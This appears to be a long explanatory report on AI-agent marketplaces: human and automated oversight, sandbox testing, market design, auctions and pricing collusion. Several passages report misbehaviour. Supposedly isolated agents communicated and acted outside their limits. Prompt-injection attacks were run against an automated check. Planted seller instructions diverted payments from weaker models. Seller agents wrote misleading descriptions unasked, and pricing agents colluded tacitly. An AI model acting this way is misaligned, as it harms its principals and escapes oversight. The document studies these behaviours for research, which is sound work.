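Tomašev and colleagues propose that people check consequential outputs, such as payments and messages to outsiders, before they take effect. A person can stop a strange request that no rule anticipated. The objection is that human review fails at high volume, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that capable agents might overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers.

Reviewing every consequential output is impractical even in a small market. If each of the 200 agents produces 30 such outputs a day, reviewers have 6,000 decisions to make. At one minute each, that takes 100 hours a day, or more than 12 full-time reviewers, for a market whose credits are worth $10,000.

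People also stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers blocked it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Still, the decline within sessions is consistent with fatigue.

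User review can fail partly because of what reviewers see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, requests did not explain what the action would do. A request to run a short command can look routine even when the command starts a long program that the user has never read.

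A clear approval request can still mislead a reviewer who sees it in isolation. Reading a customer list and writing to a supplier may each be acceptable, but an agent that does both can send the list to the supplier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes approval requests that restate what the user wanted and show the combined consequence of the agent's actions. Reviewers would be better informed but would still have as many decisions to make.

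### Fewer channels, tiers and small taxes

The simplest way to reduce approvals is to have fewer channels. If agents in the market can't send email, nobody has to check their emails. But this makes the market less useful, and adding a function takes work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolation as safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

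Sorting actions into tiers keeps more channels open while people review only the difficult cases. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. The system blocks some actions outright, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. *AESP* describes a protocol that applies eight automatic checks to each action, including a spending limit and a list of approved recipients. An action that fails any check goes to the owner's phone or other device for review, and raising the spending limit requires a fingerprint or similar confirmation.

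Tiering depends on sorting actions correctly, which people may not do well. Yan asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an agent through 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each type of action. Their rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

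People who reviewed every action in Yan's study also did at least as well as an automated reviewer, which is very different from Anthropic's result. The results probably differ because Yan's reviewers faced only 18 requests, and these concerned everyday matters like spending and deleting instead of programming commands. If so, human approval can work when requests are few and easy to understand, which supports tiering as long as the rules settle most cases without asking a person.

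*Virtual Agent Economies* describes three layers of oversight for the whole market. Automated monitors watch every transaction and enforce basic rules. A second automated layer places temporary holds on suspicious accounts or transactions and gathers evidence. Human experts review only the most complex, unusual or serious cases.

As a rough example, suppose 10 out of 100,000 daily transactions are harmful. The monitors catch nine of them and wrongly flag 1% of the rest, for a total of about 1,009 flags. If the second layer keeps all nine and clears 95% of the false alarms, people have to review about 59 cases instead of 100,000. But one harmful transaction still gets through, and about 1,000 harmless ones are delayed.

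Adding layers helps less if they share weaknesses. Three checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if their failures were independent, but 10% if they all missed the same attacks. That could happen if the monitors and the trading agents used the same AI model, since a message that fools one might fool them all. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that whoever captures the central controls could disable them or use them against others, for example by freezing a competitor's account.

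Small transaction taxes reduce the volume of messages by charging for each one. At one cent a message, an agent that sends 20 messages a day pays 20 cents, and one that sends 100,000 pays $1,000. This discourages spam and endless haggling, but it would also end any trade worth less than a cent, such as the sale of a single piece of data for a tenth of a cent. The tax hardly affects rare, harmful messages, because leaking a password would still cost only one cent.

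A more selective tax would charge for the harm itself. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a shared database in which agents pay more to add an entry that largely repeats existing ones, because repetition makes the database slower and less accurate for everyone. They note that repetition is sometimes useful, so the operator would need a reliable way to estimate each new entry's value.

### Testing the boundary

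In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation communicated with one another and acted outside their limits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Operators therefore have to measure what crosses a boundary instead of assuming that it works as designed.

One way is to plant a false secret, such as an email address that appears nowhere else, and watch for messages to it from outside. Another is to hire people to attack each channel. Neither can prove that nothing leaks, but repeated tests can limit how often a leak is likely. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate $p$ that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

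$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If all 300 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, attackers who make 10,000 attempts a day in a market would succeed about 100 times a day.

Attempts that resemble one another provide less evidence. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the automated check switched on. The success rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, or about 4% if the ten repeats of each scenario added no evidence. The attackers had also tuned their scenarios to an older model, so attacks tuned to the newer ones might succeed more often.

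Testing can help improve a boundary. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the same automated check and shared some of its successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the check. Apollo then retested it with both attacks that Anthropic had seen and attacks that it hadn't. Across the two sets combined, the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. The stronger check also missed about 2% of the attacks that the old one had caught, so an operator who changes a check needs to repeat the old tests and run new ones.

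## Building the market inside the sandbox

A secure sandbox can still contain a badly designed market. Before any agent trades, the builder has to decide who takes part, what they trade, what rules they follow, what goals they have, how much money they start with, and what to record. These decisions limit what the builder can learn from an experiment. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is a good example because its code is public and Bansal and colleagues describe the design in detail.

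### The server and its five actions

Each customer and each business in Magentic Marketplace has its own agent, which runs as a separate program. The agents send every request to a central server over HTTP, the standard that websites use, and message each other only through that server.

The server has three endpoints, which are addresses that accept requests. An agent sends its name to *register* and receives a token that identifies it from then on. It gets a list of the actions the market allows from *protocol* and carries them out through *action*. New features such as refunds appear in the list, so agents that read it can use them at once, while older agents keep working as before. The protocol doesn't depend on how an agent makes decisions, so a program with fixed rules can trade alongside one built on a language model.

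Agents can take five actions: search, send a message, propose an order, pay and receive. One of the invented customers, Alice Babel, wants a plate of crispy flautas, priced at about $10.99, from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Alice's agent searches and gets the names and descriptions of some restaurants. It messages a few of them to ask about the dish and the music. A restaurant's agent replies with a proposal that lists items, quantities and prices, and Alice's agent accepts by sending a payment with the proposal's ID. Both agents fetch their waiting messages with the receive action. A customer's agent can therefore pay for the first proposal it fetches without waiting for the others, and the tested models usually paid for the first one.

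Only customers' agents can search and pay, and only businesses' agents can make proposals. This copies the way most people shop today. It also means a restaurant can't look for customers, so these experiments don't show how shopping agents would handle unsolicited offers.

### Inventing the customers and businesses

Bansal and colleagues built one market of Mexican restaurants and another of contractors. They began with a list of items, each with an average price and a typical spread around it. Some items were distractors that filled out the menus but no customer wanted. Each customer wanted one to three of the other items and one or two amenities, and a language model turned these wishes into a written request.

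The software then creates several businesses for each customer. All of them sell everything the customer wants, along with some distractor items, at prices drawn separately for each business. Only some have the right amenities, so an agent that looks only at menus and prices can easily choose one that lacks them.

The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 restaurants, and the larger one has 100 customers and 300 restaurants, so both have three restaurants per customer. No customer's order is contained in another's, so a restaurant created for one customer can't fully satisfy anyone else. The larger market therefore has 201 more restaurants but no more good options for each customer, which makes the search harder without increasing competition among sellers.

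For the same reason, no two customers have reason to want the same restaurant, so the congestion that occurs when every job seeker uses an application tool could not occur here. The market is also static, as Bansal and colleagues acknowledge. Agents don't learn from earlier purchases, so a restaurant that deceives a customer loses no later business.

### Scoring a purchase

Magentic Marketplace adds a test of fit to the usual measure of utility, value minus price:

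$$U = V \times F - P.$$

$V$ is the value to the customer of having the whole request met, and $P$ is the price paid. $F$ is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Bansal and colleagues set $V$ at twice the average price of the desired items, so a customer who pays the average price for a suitable meal has a net gain equal to the restaurant's revenue.

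Suppose the dishes a customer wants cost $12 on average, so $V$ is $24. A suitable meal at $11 gives a utility of $13. A meal at $9 from a restaurant without live music gives −$9, because the meal counts as worthless and the customer has still paid for it. An agent that chooses the cheaper meal saves $2 on the price but leaves the customer $22 worse off overall.

Bansal and colleagues compare their agents with simple rules that use different amounts of information. Adding a third restaurant to the example, with a suitable meal at $13, shows how these rules work.

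| Rule for choosing | What the chooser knows | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Any restaurant with the right dishes | Menus | $5 |
| The cheapest with the right dishes | Menus and prices | −$9 |
| Any suitable restaurant | Menus and amenities | $12 |
| The cheapest suitable restaurant | Menus, prices and amenities | $13 |

Here, knowing the prices but not the amenities is worse than knowing neither. An agent that averages $6 has probably learned something useful from its conversations, but not enough to reliably avoid unsuitable restaurants.

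The choice of $V$ affects how bad a mistake looks. Imagine ten customers in this position, nine of whom get the $11 meal and one the unsuitable $9 meal. Their total utility is $108 out of a possible $130, or 83%. If $V$ were 1.2 times the average price instead of twice, the same purchases would score $21.60 out of $34, or 64%. Comparing agents in the same market is therefore safer than claiming that agents achieved some percentage of the possible welfare. The all-or-nothing $F$ is also unrealistically harsh, since most diners would still get something out of a good meal without a band.

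Bansal and colleagues calculate consumer welfare by adding up the customers' utilities, which leaves out the businesses. If a restaurant's agent talks a customer into paying $2 more, consumer welfare falls by $2, although the money has only moved from the customer to the restaurant. The businesses have prices but no costs, so the data can't show how much profit they made.

### Three trading rules

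In Magentic Marketplace, the customer's agent searches for businesses and decides which to approach. It talks in private with the business's agent, which then makes a proposal. This suits goods that differ in several ways, because a proposal can spell out exactly what the customer will get. But a customer's agent knows only the prices it has asked for, and a business's agent can't see what its rivals are charging.

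Free-form haggling has fewer rules. In Anthropic's office market, agents posted listings, made offers and counteroffers, and closed deals in ordinary sentences on Slack, a workplace chat service. Agents can haggle over terms the builder never thought of, such as a swap or a discount for buying two things. But software can't always tell whether two agents have reached a deal, or exactly what they agreed to.

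In 1948, Edward Chamberlin published a classroom experiment in which buyers and sellers walked around and bargained in pairs, and the agreed prices were written on a blackboard. According to EconPort's *Students / Subjects*, prices varied widely and there were more trades than economic theory predicted. The economist Vernon Smith had seen the exercise as a graduate student at Harvard and thought that different trading rules might give a different result.

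*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) describes the replacement, a double auction in which buyers and sellers make offers at the same time and everyone can hear them. In Chamberlin's version, traders had concentrated on the person in front of them. In Smith's, a buyer might call out "Buy at $1.00" and a seller "Sell at $3.60". Anyone on the other side can accept, which makes the deal binding. The two traders then drop out until the next trading period. Each period lasts five to ten minutes.

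Most financial exchanges now run double auctions by computer. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, built one for language-model agents. Their software repeatedly picks an agent at random from those that have not yet traded in the round and invites it to name a price. The agent can see the highest outstanding bid, the lowest outstanding offer to sell and the market's history.

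Suppose the highest bid is $1.80 and the lowest offer is $2.20. If a buyer's agent bids $1.70, the exchange rejects it, because a new bid must be higher than the current highest bid. A bid of $1.90 becomes the highest bid. A bid of $2.30 leads to an immediate trade at $2.20, the seller's offer price.

The way a market handles bids matters when comparing results. Struski and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment with language models, by Jia and Yuan, only recorded the prices that agents posted and matched any that crossed. Both studies reproduce Smith's market, but only Struski and colleagues' version rejects poor bids. Human traders in most of Smith's markets moved close to the predicted price within a few periods, while Struski and colleagues' agents did not get as close.

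A double auction works well when every unit is identical, as with futures contracts, because a single number is enough to describe an offer. It would work poorly for selling Alice a meal, because a bid of $11 contains no information about outdoor seating.

### Assigned values and allocative efficiency

In Smith's experiments, as in Magentic Marketplace, the experimenter decided what the goods were worth to each trader. Each buyer got a card with the most they could pay for one unit of a fictitious good, and each seller got a card with the least they could accept. Traders were to count the difference between the number on their card and the sale price as profit. Nobody could see anyone else's card. In most of the experiments the numbers stayed the same from one period to the next, so traders could learn from experience while supply and demand did not change.

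Struski and colleagues used 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with values on each side running from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers can trade without a loss, so economic theory predicts six trades at about that price. No agent had enough information to work this out at the start.

With assigned values, the builder can calculate allocative efficiency, which is the gains from trade that the market achieved as a share of the largest gains possible. The gain from one trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's minimum. Suppose three buyers value a good at $10, $8 and $5, and three sellers have minimums of $3, $6 and $9. Each wants to trade one unit. The largest possible gain comes from the two highest-value buyers trading with the two lowest-cost sellers:

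$$(10 - 3) + (8 - 6) = 9.$$

Swapping the partners doesn't change the total, since $(10 - 6) + (8 - 3)$ is also 9. The remaining buyer and seller should not trade, because the good is worth $9 to the seller and only $5 to the buyer.

Now suppose the six haggle in pairs. The $10 buyer happens to meet the $9 seller, the $8 buyer meets the $6 seller, and the $5 buyer meets the $3 seller. All three pairs can make a deal that benefits both sides. The total gain is

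$$(10 - 9) + (8 - 6) + (5 - 3) = 5,$$

so the efficiency is $5/9$, or about 56%. A market with a single trade, between the $10 buyer and the $3 seller, would have reached 78%. Counting completed deals would rank these two markets the wrong way round. Pairings like these also help to explain why Chamberlin's students could make more trades than theory predicted. In a double auction, the $10 buyer would probably hear a better offer than $9. Once the price settled between $6 and $8, the $9 seller and the $5 buyer could not trade without a loss.

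The price of a trade does not affect efficiency. If the $10 buyer pays the $3 seller $9, the seller gets $6 of the $7 gain, and if the buyer pays $4, the buyer gets $6. A market can therefore be fully efficient even though some agents consistently get bad deals for their principals, and a builder who cares about that has to measure each side's profit separately.

### Does a number on a card motivate an AI agent?

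Smith's method depends on traders wanting the profit. In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, Smith (1980) argues that credible experiments need real people making decisions about things of real value, which experimenters usually ensure by paying them their profits in cash. In two experiments, buyers and sellers also earned a commission of five cents a trade, so that a deal with almost no profit would still be worth the effort. Each person's payments were private because people may care about others' earnings as well as their own. Smith thought that make-believe profits could also be informative, but that the results would depend more on who ran the experiment, who took part and how complex the task was.

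AI agents always trade for make-believe profit, so the value on an agent's card works only as an instruction, and the wording of that instruction becomes part of the experiment. Smith told the 1962 traders that they should be willing to trade at the limit on their card rather than not trade at all. Struski and colleagues told their agents to maximise profit but didn't say whether to take a small profit now or hold out for a larger one. If an agent holds out too long and misses a trade, it may be bad at trading, or it may have read "maximise profit" as an order to bargain hard. A builder can find out which by running the same market with several versions of the instructions.

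### Asking real people what they want

Instead of assigning values, researchers can ask real people for theirs. Anthropic had Claude interview each employee before the office market opened. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*, the interviews covered the lowest prices people would accept, what they hoped to buy and how they wanted their agents to negotiate.

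Unlike the values on Smith's cards, a price given in an interview may not be the person's true limit. Suppose an employee says a snowboard must sell for at least $60 but would accept $40, and a colleague would pay $50. The agent follows its instructions and turns the offer down, so the two miss a trade that would have left them $10 better off in total. If the builder calculates efficiency from the stated prices, this loss won't show up, because the seller appears to value the snowboard more than the buyer does. The seller may have exaggerated to bargain, or may not have known what the snowboard was worth to them until somebody made an offer.

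Assigned values avoid this problem by skipping a difficult part of the agent's job, which is finding out what its user wants. Bansal and colleagues say that a customer's agent should ask its user to clarify a request, but in their experiments each agent receives a complete written one. An agent that would misunderstand a vague customer can still do well in such a market. People also care about things that rarely appear on a card. An office seller might want to give a friend a low price, and would be annoyed if the agent bargained hard.

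A builder can combine the two methods by assigning values to a simulated customer and having the agent learn them through conversation. The builder could still score the agent against the true values, and misunderstandings would show up as lost utility. But the simulated customer would probably be another language model, and its descriptions of its preferences may be clearer than most people's.

For a first test of trading rules, assigned values are usually the better choice, because the builder can tell a bad trade from a sensible one. Smith answered complaints about realism by arguing that an experiment needs to be relevant to its purpose, and that physicists don't reject observations made during a solar eclipse just because eclipses are rare. Assigned values are less suitable for testing whether agents serve people well, because the builder is then also studying how people form and express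 their wishes.

### Starting budgets and Dworkin's auction

Someone who values a good highly may be unable to buy it if their agent has no money. Anthropic gave its employees equal budgets, which ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* says came as gift cards. Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar for lasting agent economies, based on a thought experiment by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin.

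The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* sets out the steps of Dworkin's auction. Shipwreck survivors reach an uninhabited island and want to divide its resources fairly. They agree that a fair division has to pass the envy test, meaning that nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. Some divisions pass this test and still seem unfair, so Dworkin adds an auction. Each survivor gets an equal number of tokens. An auctioneer divides the resources into lots, names a price for each, and adjusts the prices until every lot has exactly one buyer.

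In Tomašev and colleagues' version, users' agents bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue. Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 credits each, and the market offers ten hours of computing time and ten searches of a private database. An equal split would pass the envy test because their bundles would be identical, but Ana mainly wants computing time and Ben mainly wants searches. If each hour and each search costs 10 credits, Ana's agent buys eight hours and two searches, and Ben's buys two hours and eight searches. Everything is sold, and both users are better off than with an equal split.

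Neither Ana nor Ben envies the other, because each could have bought the other's bundle with the same 100 credits but preferred their own. This depends on equal budgets. If Ana had 150 credits and Ben had 50, Ben could not have afforded Ana's bundle and might well envy it.

The auction can get stuck when an item can't be divided. If there is one fast computer and both users want it more than anything else, both agents will ask for it at any price up to 100 credits and neither can afford it above that, so no price leaves exactly one buyer. The operator could sell the computer by the hour or choose the buyer at random.

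A more serious objection, which Tomašev and colleagues raise themselves, is that equal budgets don't offset differences in ability between agents. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of what it buys. Suppose two users each have 100 credits and want as much computing time as possible, no matter when. Computing time costs 10 credits an hour by day and 5 at night. One user's agent notices the night rate and buys 20 hours, while the other's buys 10 hours in the daytime. The second user now envies the first, even though they started with the same budget.

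The guarantee failed because it assumes that each bidder picks the best bundle it can afford. Dworkin's survivors bid for themselves, but here an agent bids for the user, so it matters whose envy the operator checks. Tomašev and colleagues describe the test in terms of users or, alternatively, their agents. The agent version is too easy to pass, because an agent that has misunderstood its user may be satisfied with the wrong bundle.

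Dworkin knew that equal tokens would not be enough where people's talents differ. He rejected what he called a starting-gate theory, in which everyone begins with equal resources and anything that follows is fair. An operator who hands out equal credits and does not intervene afterwards relies on such a theory. Dworkin proposed asking how much insurance against a low income people would have bought if they had known their talents but not what those talents would earn, and setting taxes and compensation accordingly. The agent version would tax the users of strong agents to compensate the users of weak ones. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by the economist John Roemer that no scheme of Dworkin's kind can meet four modest requirements at once, including that it not harm the people it is meant to help.

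Issuing new credits every week would limit how far the user of a weak agent could fall behind. But if the operator tops everyone up to the same balance, a user who saved for something expensive receives fewer new credits than one who spent everything. This removes a difference that came from the users' own choices, and Dworkin wanted to keep such differences.

Unlike Dworkin's auctioneer, a sandbox builder can give every participant the same AI model. This removes most of the difference in skill, although some users will still give their agents better instructions. It doesn't help people who have no agent. Tomašev and colleagues note that the auction counts only the preferences of those who take part, so an economy that used it to divide public resources would need another way to include everyone else.

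### What to record

The records of the first eight of Smith's 1962 experiments contained the price of each deal and the numbers on the two traders' cards. Smith didn't have enough people or equipment to record the bids and offers that nobody accepted, so he later used a tape recorder. Those failed offers help explain why a trade didn't happen. If the $10 buyer and the $3 seller never trade, it may be because neither made an offer, or because one of them turned down a good one.

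A simulation can easily record everything its agents do. According to Microsoft's *Overview*, Magentic Marketplace stores every action in a database, which is possible because every action passes through the server. Struski and colleagues also examined the reasoning that their models wrote before each decision. This reasoning can suggest why an agent held out for a better price, though it may not reflect what drove the choice.

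The number of market runs matters as much as the detail in each record. Struski and colleagues ran each of their markets ten times, with five rounds each time. Agents can see what happened in earlier rounds, so one strange price in the first round can affect the other four. Each market's 50 rounds therefore count as only ten independent observations. Bansal and colleagues ran each of theirs five times, which is enough to reveal a common problem. But a failure that occurs in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in five runs, and a 35% chance of not appearing in ten.

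## What agents do in sealed simulated markets

Bansal and colleagues found several problems with how agents shop in Magentic Marketplace. They used models available in late 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and three smaller models that anyone can download. All of these are old by late-2026 standards. Some of the problems may have gone away since, but tests of newer models suggest that others remain.

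### More search results, worse purchases

The first experiment separated finding a restaurant from choosing one. In the easier version, the market gave each customer's agent the three businesses that best matched the request, and the agent only had to ask about prices and amenities and pick one. In the harder version, the agent wrote its own search queries, which were matched against menu items and returned pages of ten results.

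With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest consumer welfare the market allowed. They beat a rule that picks at random among fully suitable restaurants, so they must have compared prices as well as checked for live music. The commercial models did worse when they had to search for themselves. They still beat the two rules that ignore amenities, so asking the restaurants questions helped, but a random pick from the fully suitable restaurants would have served customers better.

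The downloadable models varied more. GPT-OSS-20b beat GPT-4o in the restaurant market with either kind of search. Qwen3-14b did badly throughout, sometimes stopping before paying and sometimes buying far too much for no clear reason.

Bansal and colleagues then varied the number of search results. In the larger restaurant market, increasing the number from three to 100 cut consumer welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so its result may not be typical of the model.

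The extra results did harm even though an agent can ignore them. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was, and some chose the wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash messaged every business on the list and did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter the text an agent has to keep track of and make a poor offer more likely to arrive first. For example, if an agent contacts two suitable restaurants and eight unsuitable ones, and all ten make offers at random speeds, an agent that accepts the first offer will choose an unsuitable restaurant 80% of the time.

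A platform could limit the damage by showing fewer results. But a business outside the top three would then never get a message, so whoever controls the ranking would largely decide who makes a sale.

### Speed beats price

Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and market. The models rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. The preference was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

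Order mattered much less in search results. When three identical businesses appeared in one list, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The small Qwen3-4b favoured the third, choosing it 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors. The stronger models could treat options fairly when they saw them all at once, but had trouble waiting for proposals that arrived one at a time.

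When agents favour the first proposal they receive, businesses compete on speed rather than price or quality. In a hypothetical market, three restaurants compete for 1,000 orders, and each meal costs $8 to make. Agents give 80% of orders to the first restaurant to reply, 15% to the second and 5% to the third. The slowest restaurant charges $10, sells 50 meals and makes $100. If it cuts its price to $9, it still sells 50 meals, because the agents don't compare prices, and makes only $50. If it buys faster software and replies first, it sells 800 meals at $10 and makes $1,600. It can then raise its price to $13 and make $4,000. Customers pay more, and the restaurant has no reason to improve its food.

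A platform could hold proposals for half a minute and deliver them together. This might work well for models that don't favour proposals by their position in a list, but Bansal and colleagues did not test it.

They caution that their markets were static, and it is hard to say which way this biases the result. In a lasting market, developers might notice that their agents overpay and tell them to wait, but businesses would also discover that being fast is profitable. *BazaarBench* (2026) comes closer to testing this by simulating a second-hand marketplace where agents keep their inventories and histories as trading goes on. But it ran only one continuation for each combination of starting market, model and instructions, so chance could account for some of the differences between them.

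The evidence on whether newer models still favour the first proposal is indirect. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, draws conclusions about a model's preferences only after the model has shown it can overcome the first-proposal effect. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that AI shoppers strongly favoured options they saw first. So order effects were still common enough in autumn 2026 for researchers to design around them, but neither paper shows how often a current agent would pay for the first proposal in Magentic Marketplace.

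### Deceptive sellers

Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses put deceptive text in their descriptions. Some claimed awards they had not won or quoted invented reviews. Others tried to frighten customers away from competitors, or planted instructions for the customer's agent to follow.

Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted them, though the more aggressive planted instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b were far easier to fool. Planted instructions often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business, and fake awards and reviews also won it extra sales. Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest model to deceive but also one of the quickest to take the first proposal, so resisting lies is evidently a separate skill from comparing offers.

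Sellers can also influence agents without lying. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measures this influence in money. If a "bestseller" label lets a business charge $2 more without losing any sales to AI shoppers, the label is worth $2. The agents responded to some marketing cues and not others, and the pattern differed from people's. A seller who assumed that agents respond like human shoppers would therefore be wrong about some cues, but could learn which ones work by experimenting.

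In *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents running on five recent models rewrite the descriptions of software tools, and buyer agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol choose among the tools. The paper reports that the sellers distorted the market by tailoring descriptions to AI buyers, without being asked to. An agent could therefore write a misleading advertisement for an honest principal who never asked for one.

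### Double auctions

Restaurants differ in many ways, so a bad purchase can have several causes. The double auction that Struski and colleagues ran in 2026 had only one good and one price, which made failures easier to trace. All the traders in a market ran on the same model, either GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

To measure convergence, Struski and colleagues used Smith's coefficient,

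$$\alpha = 100 \times \frac{\sigma_0}{P_0},$$

where $P_0$ is the predicted price of $2.00 and $\sigma_0$ is the typical distance of actual prices from it. An $\alpha$ of 10 means that trades typically happened 20 cents away from the predicted price.

| Traders | $\alpha$, round 1 | $\alpha$, round 5 | Allocative efficiency, round 1 | Allocative efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's human traders | 11.8 | 3.5 | Not given | Not given |
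| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 11.7 | 79% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 28.1 | 83% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 47% | 67% |

After five rounds, the best agents were trading about as close to the predicted price as the human traders had in their first round. The other two models showed no steady improvement. In round four, GPT-5.4's traders achieved only 36% of the possible gains, about $2.70 out of $7.50.

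The table also shows why $\alpha$ is not enough on its own. In round one, GPT-5.4's prices were closer to $2.00 than GPT-5.4 mini's, but its markets were much less efficient. Because $\alpha$ is calculated only from completed trades, a market with a few trades at sensible prices gets a good score even if traders miss most of the possible gains.

Struski and colleagues trace the losses mainly to agents holding out for a better price. Most agents improved on the best offer by one cent at a time. GPT-5.4's traders usually accepted an offer only once the gap between buyers and sellers had almost closed, whereas Gemini's accepted when the gap was still about 50 cents. Each round lasted at most 300 turns. If the gap opened to $1 before every trade and closed by a cent a turn, a round would have time for only three trades. GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round.

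Longer rounds might have produced more trades, but a slow market still wastes gains before those trades happen. Struski and colleagues point out that they didn't design the experiment to test whether smaller models make better traders, though the results might suggest it.

Newer models have done better in a simpler auction. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in markets with three buyers and three sellers. Each trader named one price, and the software matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. When traders knew their own value and how the others ranked, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 achieved 97.4%. Because traders couldn't haggle, these results don't show that newer models have lost the one-cent habit.

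Telling every trader everyone's exact values lowered efficiency to 64.1% for Opus 5.5 and 62.1% for Grok 4.7. Sellers on all ten models asked for more, and buyers on nine offered less. For example, if neither trader knows the other's limit, a seller with a cost of $4 might ask for $6, a buyer with a value of $10 might offer $8, and they trade at $7. If both limits are public, the seller may hold out for $9 and the buyer may offer only $5, so they miss a trade that would have gained them $6 in total.

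Exact information can also help. When agents bartered two kinds of goods, exact information raised Claude Sonnet 5's share of the possible gains from 72.1% to 85.6% but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 97.7% to 90.8%. With ten kinds of goods, it helped nine of the ten models. Exact information seems to help when a good deal is hard to find, and to hurt when the deal is obvious and agents disagree over how to split the gains.

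### How pricing agents came to charge more

Shops set prices again and again against the same rivals, so each can respond to what the others did last time. Most research on this uses a simulated market in which agents set prices and a formula stands in for the customers. With two sellers, the share of customers who buy from the first is

$$s_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1},$$

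where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices and the 1 represents customers who buy nothing. Most customers choose the cheaper product, but some prefer the other one anyway.

Each unit costs $1 to make. If both sellers charge $1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone. This is the Nash price, which serves as the competitive benchmark. The sellers would earn the most together at about $1.93, the price a monopoly would choose. For every 100 potential customers, each seller's profit is about $22 at the competitive price and $34 at the monopoly price. But if one seller cuts its price from $1.93 to $1.60, it earns $41 and its rival earns $17. High prices look hard to sustain because each seller is tempted to undercut the other.

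Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that two simple learning programs, competing as sellers in a simulated market, settled on prices well above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. Each program kept a table of scores for every price it might charge, given what both sellers had charged last time. It tried prices at random, raised the scores of profitable ones, and experimented less over time. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and then both prices went back up. The researchers took this as evidence that the programs had learned to punish undercutting.

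Such programs need very long training, which makes them hard to use in a real shop. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) showed that language models can do without this training. Garra (2026) describes their experiment in detail in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, seeing recent prices and their own sales and leaving notes for themselves. They reached prices above the competitive level quickly and consistently. Prices were highest when the instructions warned against undermining profitability, and lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more.

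Fish and colleagues also rewound some simulations and replaced an agent's notes with worries about starting a price war. The agent then charged more, so its notes were affecting its prices.

Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first set of instructions and 29% with the second.

### When prices stay high

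Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, studied what happens when sellers differ, as they would in a real market. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, and some had instructions to pursue only short-term profit.

| Sellers in the market | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
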